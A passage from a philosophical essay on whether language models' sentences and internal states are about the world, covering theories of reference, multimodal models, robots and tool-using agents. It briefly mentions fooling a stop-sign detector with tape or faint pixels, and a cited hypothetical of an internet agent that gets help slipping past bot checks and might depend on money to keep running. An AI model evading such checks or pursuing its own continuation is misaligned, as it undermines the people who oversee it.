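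It is also unclear whether content of this kind belongs to the system. Suppose a school uses one copy of a model as a geography tutor, and a linguist uses another copy to study what people usually write. If Poland then moved its capital, both copies would still answer "Warsaw". On the deployment view, the relevant state in the tutor would be wrong, while the same state in the linguist's copy might be right. If the linguist gave that copy to the school to use as a tutor, its state could become wrong without any change in the model or in Poland.

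The Roman example offers a partial defence. The minerals helped the concrete last whether or not anyone knew it, and users can likewise be mistaken about what a part of a model contributes. So once people have given a system a purpose, they cannot make its states mean whatever they like. But the purpose still comes from them, as the rain sensor's purpose comes from whoever installed it. Content of this kind therefore depends on people's intentions, whereas Harnad was looking for meaning intrinsic to the system.

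Post-training depends on people's intentions too, since developers decide what to reward. But rewards change the model's weights, whereas a school's decision to use a model as a tutor may change nothing inside it. This difference may not matter to an engineer checking whether the tutor is misleading pupils, but it does matter for deciding whether the model could be wrong about Poland when nobody has given it the job of being right.

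## Can a model's sentences be about the world if its internal states are not?

Suppose that no state inside a language model is about Poland, and that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków. If the model outputs "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", English speakers would call the sentence false. They would also call an out-of-date road sign false, though it has no internal states. So a sentence in a public language may have content even if nothing in the system that produced it does.

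English words already had meanings before anyone built a language model, so a theory of a model's sentences only has to explain why the model is using those words rather than producing shapes that look like them. What a word refers to can differ from what a speaker is trying to refer to. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. The neighbour means the wolfhound, but "deerhound" refers to a different breed. A model might produce words that refer even if it cannot mean anything in the way the neighbour does.

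### Chains of use

Kripke argued against the older view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt his argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which states that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, everything he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel, but the sentence is still about Peano, so it is false. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

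Kripke explained such cases by the chain of uses that leads back to the original naming. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him apart from other physicists.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words such as "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". The word still referred to a different liquid on each planet, because a different liquid had shaped its history there.

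Mandelkern and Linzen apply this account of reference to language models. The words in a model's training text have histories that lead back to what they refer to, and a speaker can refer to something with a word without knowing the word's history. If a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano, then its word refers to him too. This is a reply to sceptics who argue that models receive only the forms of words, and that form does not determine reference.

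On this view, two models' sentences can be about different things even if their internal states are the same. Suppose companies on Earth and Twin Earth train models on texts that match word for word, and the models end up with the same weights. When both output "Water is wet", their sentences would be about different liquids, and studying the weights alone could not reveal the difference.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models belong to our linguistic community. They end with a hypothetical person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by exchanging text on a screen. If Izzy learned to do this well, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The example is convincing evidence that such isolation does not prevent reference, but Izzy has a human mind, so it does not show that a system without one could refer.

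### Does each link need an intention?

Kripke added that people continue the chain only if they intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. People who hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark are not referring to the emperor when they call the aardvark. If models have no intentions, the chain seems to end with the people who wrote the training text.

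Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention cannot be very demanding, since young children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such an intention.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they can still continue the chain of uses that links a name to its referent. People usually say a familiar name automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker does not intend to change what the name refers to. Learning a name does require something that connects the new uses to the old ones. An intention does this in people, but a model's design can do it instead, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts do.

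Green doubts that models use words the way people do. A person can describe a red beach ball in plain view, or apologise, and a model may be able to do neither. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the argument that models can refer requires only that they continue our practices of naming, and that someone who could never apologise could still refer to Feynman.

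This answers Green, but Koch also suggests that models cannot depart from those practices as the aardvark's owner does, which is too strong. If a user asks a model for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, the model will use the name for the aardvark. The model's design alone therefore does not determine which use of a name it is continuing, and the rest of the conversation has to help settle it.

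Green gives a simpler argument that models' words have their usual meanings because models are sensitive to grammar. Someone who does not know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still say it while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, and it will mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the shape of those words would mean nothing. The argument also covers words such as "and", which nobody introduced by naming something.

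Koch objects that the speaker must also intend the sounds to belong to a language. An English speaker who coughs and makes a sound like "go" has not said the word. But this example does not refute Green, because the cough was not sensitive to grammar either.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join the chains because, on this view, training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. Similarly, a researcher could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out the important fact that the model produces the words again, in sentences much like those it was trained on, while the researcher ends up with only a number.

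### The loan-scoring system

A name's reference can change even when speakers intend to use the name as earlier speakers did. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and it came to refer to the island by mistake. The philosopher Gareth Evans concluded that to find what a name refers to, we should look at where the information speakers associate with it mostly comes from. Today most of what people believe about Madagascar comes from the island.

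In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever use this idea to remove intentions from the theory. As in their later work on alien content, they want to avoid assuming that AI systems must get content the way people do. One of their examples is a system that scores loan applications and labels some applicants "high risk". The system has no intentions about the label, and we could not discover what the label means by reading the weights. On their view, the label's content comes from its causal history.

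In an invented example, a bank has records of 1,000 loans. 100 of the borrowers failed to repay, and the bank labels them "high risk". Engineers train the system on these records, and it learns to rely heavily on postcodes. It then labels Ada "high risk" because of where she lives, although she is very likely to repay. The label was first applied to people who did not repay, so the output is about the risk of not repaying, and it is wrong about Ada. The internal state behind the output may track only her postcode, and may be right about that.

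If bank staff had labelled nearly everyone from one district "high risk", whether or not they repaid, the district would be the main cause of the label in the training data. If the main cause alone fixed the label's meaning, "high risk" would mean "from that district". Kripke's theory gives a better answer, because the staff were misapplying an English phrase that already had a meaning. So what we take the label to mean depends on which part of the causal history we use.

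For names, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, then on this proposal a system that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

They add that a model has only one vector for the name. This is true only where text enters the model, since later layers can distinguish Lagos in Nigeria from Lagos in Portugal. The objection still holds, because the information about this applicant arrived after training. To answer it, the proposal would have to count what the system receives when it is used.

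### Naming practices and the functions of words

Grindrod, who doubted that post-training could give content to a model that lacked it, thinks we should start with theories of what it takes to produce meaningful language, not theories of mental content, because the question is whether models produce such language.

On one such theory, from Evans's later work, each name has a naming practice, which is a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to or correct the information, while consumers only learn it from others. People who live in Lagos are producers for the name "Lagos" and someone who has only read about the city is a consumer, but both can use the name to refer to it.

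Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored a lot of information associated with those names, since they can answer questions about a place and rephrase or expand on their answers. But they depend on people who can go and look at the things the names refer to.

Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular practice, partly because many names belong to more than one. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that later text might settle which practice a use of the name belongs to. If a model's reply mentions Lagos and then discusses the Algarve, for example, the name would refer to the Portuguese town.

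Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory, on which words stay in use for much the same reason as the monkeys' alarm calls. People go on saying "rain", and others go on responding to it, partly because this often gives listeners true beliefs about rain. Any use of the word that descends from earlier ones in the right way has the function of producing such beliefs, whatever is in the speaker's mind. Unlike the ants' marks, a model's words have this ancestry, because the model learned when to produce them from a long record of how people used them.

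Grindrod denies that a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, can produce sentences about the world. On this view, the model's analysis of language is too shallow for a word's function to explain why the model produced it. But people's use of "rain" explains the statistics in both bigram models and large language models, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

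### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the idea that models can borrow meaning without having intentions. Their argument has two premises:

1. What is produced has a literal meaning only if whoever or whatever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs about the words.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

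They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees what it is and thinks she means the sports equipment. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Intentions also seem to matter when a word's meaning depends on context. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age.

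These intentions need not be conscious, as long as a concept of the animal causes Sita to use the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models don't meet even this condition, because splitting text into tokens discards information about which units have meaning, and because "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. The same kind of network can also process images or proteins, so nothing in it marks its inputs as language.

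These reasons are not decisive. The vectors change in later layers, and we cannot tell from the general design of networks what a particular network has learned. The blogger anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability* that people have intentions even though no neuron has them by itself.

The first premise matters more for inherited meaning. Words plausibly have meanings because people once used them with intentions, but Grindrod, following Emma Borg, notes that establishing a convention could require intentions even if following it does not always require them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept some exceptions. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat was meant, her report takes its meaning from the first speaker. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* also has meaning, because Carson had the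 relevant intentions and the machine preserved her text.

The premise must therefore allow for processes that preserve meaning. The dispute is then about whether a language model is one of them. A model often produces sentences nobody has written before, so it cannot simply be copying them.

Lederman and Mahowald explain how a new sentence could get its meaning from old ones. For example, a program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its data. If it outputs "Plato was born in 1564", the result is new and false but still meaningful. It inherits its words from earlier texts and its structure from the original sentence. A program that picked single words at random could produce the same sentence by chance. The words would have meaning but, according to Lederman and Mahowald, the sentence would not, because nothing connects the words in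 the right way.

They argue that language models are more like the first program. Models trained on text people can understand reliably produce more of it, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote exactly the sentences we write, a model trained on their text would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive only to statistics, not to whether anyone can understand the text.

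The English* example changes what the training text means, but speakers of English* still understand their own sentences. A photocopier would also treat a page of English* exactly like a page of English, and each copy would still mean what its original meant, so a process can preserve meaning without being able to detect it. One could still doubt that a language model's recombination of words is enough like copying, but the English* example gives no reason for that doubt.

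The argument works better for particular sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If a model produced this with no further context, there might be no fact about who was wearing the glasses, or whose they were. The model's other sentences could still mean something. Green makes a similar point about "Aristotle", which can refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Onassis. The rest of the text often settles which one is meant, and where it does not, the name is ambiguous, as it sometimes is when people use it.

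Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer concerns. They say readers give the answer an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it and choosing the interpretation most likely to teach them something. This explains how meaningless answers could be useful, but readers have no need to pretend if models do preserve meaning.

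### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for inherited meaning. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and executed in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before.

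In another case they describe, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then discusses them. Even the things named are new, so no earlier text could have referred to them.

Perhaps the new names get their reference from people's intentions at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a difficulty for each:

| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
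|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers | Models without such training can probably invent names too |
| People who built the model | One team might build it as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A program that generates random prompts might produce the same request by chance |
| The reader | A frog might evolve to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, and a listener could learn from it, but it would not be using the English word |

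Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's answers are true or false because people designed it to give true answers to questions. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be right, although it has no intentions, because its designers made it to display true readings. Wheeler also describes emails from a bank to "Samuel", the name of both a father and a son who share an email account. Each message refers to one of them, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. The bank's general intentions and the form each Samuel filled in determine which one.

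This can explain why a designer need not have thought of every case in advance. A thermostat can display 70.3 degrees even if nobody ever considered that temperature. But the example of the two teams is still a problem, because it seems odd that only the chatbot's new names would refer when both models produce the same text. Deployment functions have a similar consequence, since they also depend on what people want a system for.

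The designers' general intention also does not determine which person a new name refers to. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just and Couthon, who served on the Committee of Public Safety and were executed with Robespierre. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in particular, either the other details of the text or something in the model must single him out.

Koch thinks that models could in principle introduce names by description. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the rest of the text, so its reference would depend partly on the meanings that the text's words have inherited. But on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for that person. The description could pick out a person without explaining why the name refers to them.

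Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have the required intention, if a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many situations and is easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we attribute that belief to the model, we can predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. A full account of its weights would be more accurate but far harder to use. The chatbot ELIZA's short list of rules best explains its behaviour, so on this view it has no beliefs, even if it fools someone for an hour.

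Attitudes of this kind do not require consciousness or great intelligence. They would solve the problem of new names, but they conflict with the idea that only a model's sentences are about the world, because a model that intends to name Robespierre already has an attitude about him. Someone who holds that the sentences have content but the model has no attitudes could instead deny that the new names refer, and keep the inherited account for everything else. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option, although it means that some apparently meaningful text is not meaningful.

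### Truth without tracking

Inherited meaning determines what would make a sentence true, but it does not make the system sensitive to whether the sentence is true. Suppose a program fills the gap in "It is raining in ___" with a city chosen at random from a list of 50. Like the program that swaps names, it produces meaningful sentences. The program has a 20% chance of being right when it is raining in ten of the cities and an 80% chance when it is raining in 40, although nothing in the program has changed.

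A language model answers questions about capitals far better than a program that picks cities at random. Chains of use cannot explain the difference, because "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw in both programs' outputs. Rhee accepts that the histories of words may connect a model with earlier human uses, but thinks these histories do not fully describe the model's reference. To explain the model's success, we need to know what its internal states respond to and how it uses them.

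A model can produce a false sentence without having a mistaken internal state. If Poland moved its capital, the English sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would be false, even if the internal state that produced it accurately represented what people write.

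## Do cameras, robot bodies and live tools change what a system represents?

A text-only model learns about rain from what people wrote about it. Light from a wet street reaches a camera whether or not anyone has described the weather, so a model with a camera seems not to depend on those descriptions. But the camera turns the light into pixels, and a state that responds to pixels might represent only the pixels.

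### Stop signs and altered images

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program called StopSignDetector. Engineers train it on photographs with and without stop signs until a light blinks for most of the photographs with stop signs and few of the others. Nobody can follow the calculation, but some pattern in the numbers that encode a photograph must make the light blink. Cappelen and Dever call this pattern property S.

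A photograph can show a stop sign without containing the pattern S. A few bits of coloured tape on the sign, a slightly different camera angle, or a layer of pixels too faint for people to notice can keep the light off. Engineers call this a misclassification, but Cappelen and Dever point out that calling it that assumes the program was detecting stop signs. If the program's state is about S, the state was correct, because the photograph lacked S.

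Both answers predict that the light will stay off. They disagree about which cases are errors:

| What happens | If the state is about stop signs | If the state is about S |
|---|---|---|
| Tape on a stop sign keeps the light off | Wrong | Right |
| Faint pixels added to a picture of a tree make the light blink | Wrong | Right |
| Two programs trained on the same photographs disagree about a new one | One is wrong | Both may be right, about different properties |
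| After retraining, the light blinks for taped signs too | The program is more accurate | The program represents something new |

The last column cannot contain errors, because S is whatever pattern makes the light blink. That is a strong reason to reject S, just as it was a reason to reject "a cat or a small fox" as the content of Joan's belief. S explains why the light stayed off, but if a car relied on the program and drove through a junction, we would also want to say what the program got wrong.

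Rejecting S does not show that the state is about stop signs. The training software compared the program's output with the pile each photograph was in, so if someone mistakenly put a photograph of a red restaurant sign in the stop-sign pile, the software rewarded the program for blinking at it. "Photograph of a stop sign" also fits the training as well as "stop sign" does. If engineers kept the same camera but adjusted the program according to whether a car stopped where it should, blinking at a stop sign on a poster would count as a failure.

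One could avoid the question by treating the blinking light simply as evidence of a stop sign. Cappelen and Dever reply that we would still need a reason to expect S and stop signs to occur together in new photographs. Even if they do in 99.9% of ordinary photographs, someone trying to fool the program can use only photographs in which they don't. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a good theory of when to trust the light would almost be a theory of content. But they seem too pessimistic about the program, since ordinary stop signs do cause photographs of them to have S. People also miss well-camouflaged signs, but we don't conclude that they never see signs.

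### Pictures and captions

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In their view, rewarding a text-only model for accurate answers can be enough, and adding a new kind of input does not by itself give a system a new standard of success.

Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a vector, and training makes the vectors of true pairs more similar and those of other pairs less similar. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the error for picture i is, leaving out a scaling constant,

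−ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)).

With three captions and equal similarities, the error is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the similarity with the right caption rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, the error falls to about 0.24. The right caption is only the one that came with the picture, so if a photograph of a flooded street came with the caption "Dry season in Lagos", training would reward CLIP for matching them.

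Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP's states carry information about the world, but doubt that training gives them the function of carrying it. This seems hard to reconcile with their argument that a language model may track facts because that is the most efficient way to predict text. Tracking dogs might likewise be the most efficient way to match thousands of dog pictures with their captions. One difference is that a person can write a caption by looking only at the photograph, so CLIP may need to track only how things look in photographs.

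Engineers can also connect an image encoder to a trained language model without changing the language model's weights, as in Flamingo. Training on pictures then cannot give the language model's own states new functions, although it might give functions to the new connection between the encoder and the language model.

A model that receives images may not rely on them much. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked six models to name the object's colour. The models gave the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. They were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to do so when the question named the object, for example as a banana, instead of calling it "the object". The state behind the answer "purple" therefore responds to the picture, but what the model has learned about the word "banana" also affects the answer.

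### Two ways to give a model a body

In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks an instruction such as "clean up the spill" into simple steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. If the robot drops the sponge, nothing in the language model changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about.

A vision-language-action model combines these jobs. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current boom to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that generated robot actions directly. A recent example, Gemini Robotics On-Device, takes in text, images and numbers for the positions of the robot's own parts, and outputs movements as numbers, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google still develops models that coordinate other tools, such as the one Hansen and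 Xu (2026) present in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training keeps some states in models like Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series because those states help the model bring about certain results in the world. Whether this is true depends on what the training rewards. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) and the On-Device model card both list images, text, and robot sensor and action data as the training data. This data could be used for two quite different kinds of training.

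One way to train a robot is by imitation. A person steers the robot, and the model learns to make the same movements. If the person drops a cup, a model that copies the movement exactly has no training error, just as a language model has little error if it predicts a false sentence that someone wrote. Whether the task succeeds affects this training only because people usually succeed and developers can discard recordings of failures.

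The other kind uses the results of the robot's own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how Physical Intelligence began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The company then let the robot try tasks such as folding laundry, labelled each attempt with its outcome, and sometimes had an expert take over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate, from the robot's observations, how far the robot was from success, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is done.

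The estimates show which actions helped. If V(o) is the estimate for an observation o, and r is the reward at each step, the advantage of an action is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Suppose a robot starts a fold when the estimate is −0.50, and the time the fold takes reduces the reward by 0.05. If the estimate afterwards is −0.40, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.05, so the fold went better than expected. If the shirt slips and the estimate falls to −0.60, the advantage is −0.15. The model trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled as such, so that it can later produce good ones.

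This method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The model's training therefore depends on what the robot achieves in the world, but it also depends on human judgement. If someone labels a badly folded shirt a success, the training rewards the bad fold, just as a rater who hadn't heard that Poland had moved its capital would reward "Warsaw". The training is tied more closely to the facts here, because the person judging the fold can look at the shirt, and what the robot's camera sees next also depends on what happened to the shirt.

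### What robots learn to respond to

Training a model to act does not guarantee that its states track what we expect. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on simulated tabletop tasks. They left the objects in place but changed the instruction to another task that was possible in the same scene. When one scene had been paired with ten different tasks in training, the model completed the new task 97% of the time. When each task had its own arrangement of objects, the model did the new task at most 1% of the time and almost always did the task usually paired with that arrangement. In the second case, we might have taken one of the model's states to represent the instruction "pick up the milk" when the arrangement of the objects was controlling what it did.

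Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model behaved differently in the second kind of scene, completing the new task in 28% of trials, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Two models can therefore learn to rely on different things even when the same features of a scene identify the task.

Xie and Alanwar also painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image for one model, with a different colour for each of ten tasks. The square and the instruction each identified the task perfectly. When the instruction conflicted with the square, this model followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. The model had not learned to use the square, probably because it could already use the instruction. This is a useful example for theories of selected function because training did not produce a state whose function was to respond to the square,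 even though the square carried all the information the model needed.

### Looking before answering

An agent could check a rain gauge before it says whether it is raining in Lagos. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such agents as a language model plus a "harness", the software that calls tools and builds the model's prompts. The harness might fetch a reading of 4 millimetres and add it to the prompt. The model's answer would then depend on today's rain, even if the model still receives only text.

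A perception-like state must respond to something and have the job of doing so. Connecting a gauge to a finished model makes some of its states respond to the rain but doesn't give them a new job, though they might already have a suitable one. Someone who has learned to read instruments can read a new gauge without further training, and if the gauge sticks, they will be wrong about the rain. Similarly, if post-training rewarded a model for using reports in its prompts to work out what was true, its states might have a general job that covers a gauge it has never used.

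What the training rewarded matters to what the agent's states represent. Suppose the gauge sticks at 4 millimetres on a dry day and the agent says it is raining. That answer would succeed under training that rewarded faithful summaries of reports, but fail under training that rewarded correct answers about the weather. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that tools improve a model's performance and ground it. Better performance alone does not show whether the model's states are about the rain or the reading.

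It is also unclear which part of the agent has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest several candidates, including the language model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system and a loop of tool use over time. They think different parts may get content in different ways. In the Lagos agent, the gauge gets its function from its maker, the words in the prompt have their ordinary English meanings, and the model's states get any functions they have from training. Radical interpretation seems to favour the whole agent, because the whole agent collects the evidence and acts on it. If the agent saves "umbrella needed" in a file and reads it in a later session, the whole system has kept a record without any change to the model's weights.

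What counts as the proximal cause also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. For the model alone, it is the text of the reading, but for an agent that includes the gauge, it is water. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto constantly relies on his notebook, can easily consult it, automatically accepts its contents and consciously endorsed them in the past. An agent's memory file could meet the first three conditions, but not the fourth unless the agent is conscious. A website the agent visits once would not meet the first. Cappelen and Dever note that Clark and Chalmers allow for cases with no definite answer, and mainly use the extended-mind idea to suggest that AI systems could become part of their users' minds.

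### The case for a body

Xie and Alanwar defend a recent version of the view that no amount of text, or even tool use, can replace experience. They compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speakers share. The number is public, but each person's senses supply the content of the entry. On their account, a text-only model can learn how the entries are related, but it has to infer their contents from neighbouring entries. They also cite Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who argue that shared experience of the world makes utterances meaningful.

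Xie and Alanwar use "content" to mean something closer to how someone pictures or thinks of a thing than to what a word is about. They cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. If those differences determined what the word was about, two people could say opposite things about penguins without disagreeing. Xie and Alanwar also accept Putnam's point that people can use "elm" correctly without being able to tell an elm from a beech. Their argument gives us reason to think a text-only model lacks much of what people know from seeing and touching things, but no reason to think its states cannot be about those things.

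Another argument starts from the fact that animals have to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan, who reject the argument, cite Antonio Damasio's view that reasoning depends on regulating the body, and a theory that living is itself a kind of cognition. An animal that mistakes a stone for food goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a robot that folds a shirt badly loses nothing unless someone has decided that this counts as a failure. One could conclude that the animal's states have their own standard of correctness, whereas the robot's standard comes from its developers.

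Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal, and that an agent without a body could pursue equally demanding goals. They imagine one that earns money on the internet by selling code and data processing, with a person helping it transfer funds and get past checks for bots. Their reply is reasonable as a point about intelligence, which is their subject, but it does not answer the worry that the standard of success is borrowed, because a person also sets this agent's goal.

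However, whether this worry applies does not depend on whether the system has a body. A laundry robot has a body, but its standard of success still comes from the people who label its attempts. Ma and Narayanan assume that their agent can compute at almost no cost. If it had to pay for its computing and would stop running when the money ran out, its mistakes would affect its survival even though it had no body.
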